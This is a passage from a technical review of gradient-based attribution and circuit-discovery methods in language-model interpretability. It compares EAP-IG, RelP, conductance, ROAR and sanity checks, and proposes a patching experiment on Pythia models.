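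| Edges | EAP-IG, 5 steps | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| | Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| | Matryoshka Attribution, more small circuits in training | 6.29 | 0.92 |

Exact patching that corrupts a clean run beats plain attribution patching by a wide margin, so errors in the linear estimate do hurt performance at the level of whole heads and layers. Integrated gradients do better than both. The direction of patching matters more than the choice between exact effects and gradients. Restoring one component in a corrupted run barely beats a random ranking, as one would expect if the tasks, like the earlier AND gate, need many components at once.

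RelP improves on attribution patching but falls well short of exact patching. It closely matches patching effects on whole layers in IOI, but that evidently isn't enough to produce good circuits on all these tasks. The version in the table leaves the gradient through the attention softmax unchanged, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did.

Training raised CPR from 1.33 to 2.06 but hardly changed compactness. For edges, the default version had more than four times the CPR of EAP-IG but lower compactness. Training with more small circuits almost closed the compactness gap and kept most of the CPR gain.

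These results put the method's lead on the official leaderboard, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, in a different light. The leaderboard uses CPR, and Arora and colleagues name two flaws in it:

- Faithfulness can rise far above 1, as noted earlier, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, their edge circuits had a CPR of 10.59.
- The ten sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, but CPR measures the area on a linear scale. Circuits with more than half the edges determine about half the score, and those with less than 10% determine only about a tenth. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

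Matryoshka Attribution is clearly better than EAP-IG at finding components that push towards the right answer, but the two are about equally good at finding a small set of edges that keeps the answer right.

### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit can score well on these measures and still depend heavily on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this instability from the scores for single prompts to the final circuit.

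Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 Small showed that an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact patching doesn't use gradients, so some of the variation has nothing to do with them. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Variation in scores between prompts doesn't necessarily make a circuit unstable, because researchers average the scores before building the circuit. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is small for an edge with a large effect, but it can push an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues show that exact patching scores vary, but they didn't build circuits from those scores, so their results don't show whether the circuits would vary too.

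They measured the stability of EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
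| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an index of 0.561 share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to about 89 shared edges. They also found that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

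Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two new ones of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is robust even though individual edges fluctuate, but a difference in dataset size or in the prompts could also explain the gap.

Their most dramatic figures come from changing the method's settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, overlap with a reference circuit fell to 0.086 on the year task, where circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three, and to 0.071 on IOI, where circuits of nine and six edges shared one. These circuits are tiny, and the nine-edge IOI circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do.

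### Reducing the variance with conductance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to the formula in EAP-IG. If $a^k$ is an activation at step $k$ of $K$ between the two prompts, and $g^k$ is the gradient there, EAP-IG and their alternative, CEAP, give it the scores

$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

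EAP-IG weights the gradients at every step equally, as though the activation changed at a constant rate, while CEAP weights each one by how much the activation changes during that step, a quantity called conductance.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the input $x$ moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first branch has activation $y = x^2$ and contributes $y^2$. The second has activation $y = x$ and contributes $0.8y$. Patching the first changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.8. With many steps, CEAP gives these same scores, but EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, so it ranks the weaker branch higher. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. In a transformer, branches also interact through later layers, and the theorem does not cover that case.

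They tested CEAP on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The overlap with CEAP was higher than or about the same as with EAP-IG, and the circuits were similarly faithful. So the new formula reduces the variance in some cases but doesn't remove it. It also may not give better circuits. When Arora and colleagues scored heads and MLP layers with both formulas on MIB, using five steps, CPR was 0.83 for conductance and 0.82 for integrated gradients.

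Wu and colleagues think a better score can't remove the variation between phrasings, because the model itself uses different circuits for different sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual subject–verb agreement prompts fell into two groups, with large overlap within each group and almost none between them. The index of 0.799 for paraphrases is compatible with this because it compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. The average circuit for a dataset that mixes templates can be stable without describing what the model does on any one prompt.

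They consider another kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can have an extreme score on a single prompt, because faithfulness is a ratio and becomes unstable when the full model's response is small. If the full model's metric changes by 0.01 between the two prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the two changes differ by only 0.1.

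### Circuits shared across prompts and tasks

Even a stable circuit may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components by EAP-IG. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the prompts. They then compared how much accuracy fell when they ablated a task's own circuit with the average drop when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks.

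| What the circuit contains | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recur from prompt to prompt. The difference in specificity also appeared with RelP, where removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's caused an extra loss of 5.4 points for heads and MLP layers and 26.8 points for neurons.

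The composition of the circuits explains much of this. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. A circuit like that includes most of the model's MLP layers, and removing them would damage performance on almost any task. This can happen even if the gradient scores are right, because those layers are important for every task.

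The choice of score still has a large effect on the circuit. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Overlap between two tasks' circuits may therefore reflect which components the method tends to select as much as any computation the tasks share.

Learned features didn't combine the advantages of both kinds of circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

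## Tests that a gradient score should pass

A circuit can be faithful even when the scores used to find it are inaccurate, so researchers also test the scores directly. The oldest of these tests come from image classification, where pixels are scored instead of components, and not all of them apply to heads and neurons.

### Randomizing the weights

A score that stays the same when a model's weights become random can't reflect anything the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods for this flaw on image classifiers. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and recalculated the pixel scores at each stage. They also trained models on randomly shuffled labels and compared their scores with those from normally trained models.

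Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. Both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the weights are.

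Attribution patching could also give a trained and an untrained model similar absolute scores across positions, even if the gradients were useless. If two prompts first differ at the fifth token, they produce identical activations at the first four positions in any left-to-right language model, so those positions score zero. Comparing different heads at the same position avoids this problem.

A randomization test could also help explain Ye's results. Ye suggests that a component's depth determines the size of its gradient, regardless of its causal importance. If so, an untrained transformer of the same shape should have a similar pattern of gradient norms across layers. Ye doesn't report this check, which would need no interventions.

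Passing a randomization check is weak evidence that a score is good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, the sum of a head's weights would pass, although it is a poor guide to what the head does.

Failing a randomization test can also be misleading. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that when the top layers are randomized first, scores can stay deceptively similar because patterns from the input survive. The result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on images that contained several objects.

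There is less evidence from language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Automatically written descriptions of the features scored about as well in models with random weights as in trained ones. The paper did not test gradients, but its result means that a readable description of a feature with a high gradient score is little evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned.

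### Rescaling the weights without changing the model

Another test is to change the weights in a way that leaves every output the same. A measure of importance should then stay the same too, but Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that weight-gradient norms do not.

Information passes through a head's value matrix and then its output matrix, so multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the head's contribution unchanged. The table illustrates this with a single number for each matrix, $u$ and $v$, and the metric $M = uv$.

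| Quantity | $u=2,\ v=3$ | $u=20,\ v=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient with respect to $u$ | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient with respect to $v$ | 2 | 20 |
| Norm of both gradients | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| $u$ times its gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of removing the component | −6 | −6 |

Kim proves that rescaling of this kind can put a model's heads in any order by gradient norm, as long as the gradients aren't zero. The result applies to Ye's score, which uses the value and output matrices. Attribution patching of head outputs and the mask gradient both pass the test, because the rescaling changes neither a head's output nor the gradient with respect to that output.

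It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, a median of only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after rescaling, and the median was the same for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. But Kim chose the scales, and the eight public models Kim checked were already close to balanced, needing factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to equalize the paired matrices. The theorem shows that what the model computes doesn't determine the norm, but not that uneven scales caused the mismatch Ye found.

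Engineers sometimes rescale weights, for example before storing them at lower precision. If they then prune by gradient norm, the rescaling can change which heads they delete. In Kim's most extreme case, pruning removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient norms from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier. The two sets of removed heads differed by four heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.9% and 94.8%.

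Multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of the weights kept the top three heads the same in all 66 tests, and so did balancing the matrices first. Kim notes that a stable ranking isn't necessarily useful. With a stable ranking, the same heads are removed from both versions of a model, but they may be the wrong heads to remove.

### Removing pixels and retraining

One test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure the drop in accuracy, but the altered images are unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem with ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, trained new models from scratch, and measured their accuracy.

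An ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but a model retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar images, not from lost information. In this retraining test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random choice at identifying important pixels. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

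The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. The original may have relied heavily on certain pixels, while the new model learned to use others that carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy after retraining still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been either unimportant or redundant, so Hooker and colleagues remove several fractions of the pixels to look for the point at which a redundant group has been removed entirely.

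ROAR scores can also depend on the shape of the removed region. Blurring a map of pixel scores can't add information about the model, but in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when the removed pixels formed a random rectangle covering half the image.

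Retraining a model from scratch without some of its attention heads makes little sense as a test of which heads matter. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so if one were missing, another could learn the same function. Retraining would therefore measure how many heads the task needs, not which ones the original model uses.

A model can instead learn from the start to handle missing input tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token later gives it a familiar kind of input. Randomly switching off heads during training would be the equivalent for components, but it might also teach the model to compensate for missing heads and so change the redundancy the test is meant to measure.

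### Models with a known answer

If researchers build the circuit themselves, they can compare a score with the right answer. Gradient methods have done well in these tests, both on programs compiled with Tracr and on the InterpBench models.

Models with known circuits may be too easy a test. A compiled transformer has one clean mechanism and no leftover components from training. InterpBench models are trained so that changing a circuit component changes the output as the planted algorithm specifies, which leaves little room for a backup component to compensate. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a gradient score will work on models where redundancy is common.

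*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead built known answers into a pretrained model. It fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. In one set of 80 models, after accounting for the field's identity and value, whether the rule used a field explained 19% of the variation in its score for the gradient and 56% for RelP, compared with less than 3% for the methods that didn't use gradients.

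Zhong and colleagues also gave another language model the scores and ten of the fine-tuned model's decisions, and asked it to work out the rule. When the fine-tuned models had not been trained to explain themselves, its rules predicted 77.9% of new decisions with gradient scores, 79.7% with RelP scores, and 75.0% without scores.

Gradient scores for sparse autoencoder features carried almost no information about the rule. The features' descriptions may explain this result, because Zhong and colleagues matched features to fields by what the descriptions mentioned.

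These results show that gradients can identify which inputs matter to a pretrained model. They don't show whether gradients can identify the important components, because nobody knows which heads or neurons carry out the planted rules.

### Comparison with random selections

Removing almost any large part of an input or a model does some damage, so a selection needs a random baseline. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of input tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They calculated a win rate, the share of 50 random selections of the same size that preserved the model's prediction less well.

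With deletion, gradient scores had a win rate below 50% in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 4 of 28 for attention weights. Basu and Chakraborty call every win rate below 50% "anti-faithful", but some were as high as 49.6%, barely different from chance. Gradient scores did very well in other cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, their win rate was 97.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but 46.0% on the sentiment of short film reviews.

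The choice of intervention sometimes reversed the result. On the sentence test in Llama-3.2, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. The gradient's win rates were 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement. This consistency is stronger evidence for the gradient score because the result doesn't depend on one kind of intervention.

When testing components, each random set should contain as many heads and MLP layers as the selected set, drawn from the same depths. Otherwise a score could beat the random sets just by ranking large MLP layers highly. The number of random sets also limits the strength of the evidence. A selection that beats all $m$ of them has a $p$-value of $1/(m+1)$, the smallest possible, which is about 0.02 for 50 sets and 0.01 for 99.

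*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) develops formal tests of whether a whole circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Of six published circuits, those built into models by design met the ideal criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A circuit chosen by gradient score could fail such a test because the scores are inaccurate, the cutoff is badly chosen, or the behaviour isn't confined to a small part of the model.

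### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the total change in output. They are also linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. As Arora and colleagues explain, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that scores with both properties can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

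The functions $x$, $2x - x^2$ and $3x - 2x^2$ all equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness therefore requires $x$ to have a score of 1 for all three. But their slopes at $x = 1$ are 1, 0 and −1, so the score doesn't show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, leave it about the same or lower it.

The same score correctly gives the effect of resetting $x$ to 0, which lowers the output by 1 in every case. The theorem is therefore a reason not to use a score to answer a question it wasn't designed for. It also gives no estimate of how often such scores fail in trained language models.

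Attribution patching is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It can still be inaccurate for large changes. For example, for $2x - x^2$, it wrongly predicts that resetting $x$ from 1 to 0 would have no effect.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution. First, their method learns only an order, which adding a constant to every score wouldn't change. This defence is weak, because a ranking by integrated gradients has the same property. Second, their method directly optimizes the task the researcher cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is more convincing, although a ranking optimized for one task still has to be tested on new prompts and other tasks.

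### An experiment on pretrained models

None of these tests settles whether the mismatch Ye found also occurs in pretrained models. The six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters are well suited to testing this because they share their training data. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 410-million-parameter model has 24, so comparing them would help separate the effect of size from that of depth.

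The experiment could use IOI and subject–verb agreement, with the logit difference as the metric for both scores and interventions. Each model would need four scores for every attention head and MLP layer:

- Ye's weight-gradient norm;
- the same norm multiplied by the norm of the weights, as Kim suggests;
- the mask gradient;
- attribution patching.

For each task, gradient scores would be computed on 200 prompt pairs, and component effects would be measured on another 200 with different sentence templates. Each component's effect would be measured by activation patching, zero ablation and mean ablation. Attribution patching and the mask gradient would each be compared with their matching intervention, while the weight-gradient norm, which has none, would be compared with all three. Comparing the effects measured on two halves of the second prompt set would show how well even a very good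 score could be expected to predict them.

**Ranking within layers.** Gradient scores and causal effects can correlate simply because both vary with depth. Suppose two heads in an early layer have gradient scores of 10 and 11 and effects of 5 and 4, while two heads in a late layer have scores of 1 and 2 and effects of 2 and 1. The rank correlation over all four heads is 0.6, although the score gets the order wrong in both layers. The experiment should therefore rank heads within each layer and average the correlations. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so the average for an uninformative score would typically be within about 0.03 of zero.

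A study that evaluates a gradient score should report top-$k$ recall as well as correlation, because correlation counts unimportant heads as much as important ones. Top-$k$ recall is the share of the $k$ components with the largest measured effects that are also among the $k$ with the highest scores. It matters most to researchers who plan to patch the highest-scoring components anyway.

**Joint interventions.** For each score, the experiment would patch the top 1%, 5% and 10% of components together and compare the damage with that from patching 99 random sets matched for size, component type and depth. It would also test Ye's explanation by patching groups of Heroes and Bloats. It would use half of the test prompts to identify these groups and the other half to measure the damage, which avoids the selection effect in Ye's comparison. Ye's cutoff of 6 places out of 20 corresponds to 12 places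 out of 40 within a layer of Pythia-12B.

The table gives the number of forward passes for one task in Pythia-12B, which has 1,440 heads and 36 MLP layers. A backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Step | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| All four gradient scores | 200 pairs × 4 | 800 |
| Unmodified runs on the test prompts | 200 pairs × 2 | 400 |
| Single interventions | 1,476 components × 3 × 200 | 885,600 |
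| Top-ranked sets and their random sets | 12 × 100 sets × 200 | 240,000 |
| Heroes, Bloats and their random sets | 2 × 100 sets × 100 | 20,000 |
| Total | | 1,146,800 |

This experiment would take about an hour and a half, plus overhead, on a modern data-centre chip, which can sustain 100 trillion operations per second. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 20-token prompt needs about 480 billion operations. Patching each of the model's 737,280 neurons on 200 prompt pairs would take about 147 million passes, so a neuron-level experiment would have to test a sample of them.

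The combination of results would help distinguish the possible causes of a mismatch.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The weight-gradient norm does badly and attribution patching does well | The norm is the wrong score, and the straight-line approximation is adequate |
| Attribution patching disagrees with activation patching | The slope changes along the patch |
| The norm does well over all heads but badly within layers | The norm mostly reflects depth |
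| Patching Bloats together exceeds the sum of their single effects by more than it does for random sets | The Bloats are redundant with one another |

Several of these could be true at once, and the answer could change with model size. Running the gradient scores on untrained copies of the same models would take little extra compute and show how much of any depth pattern comes from the architecture.
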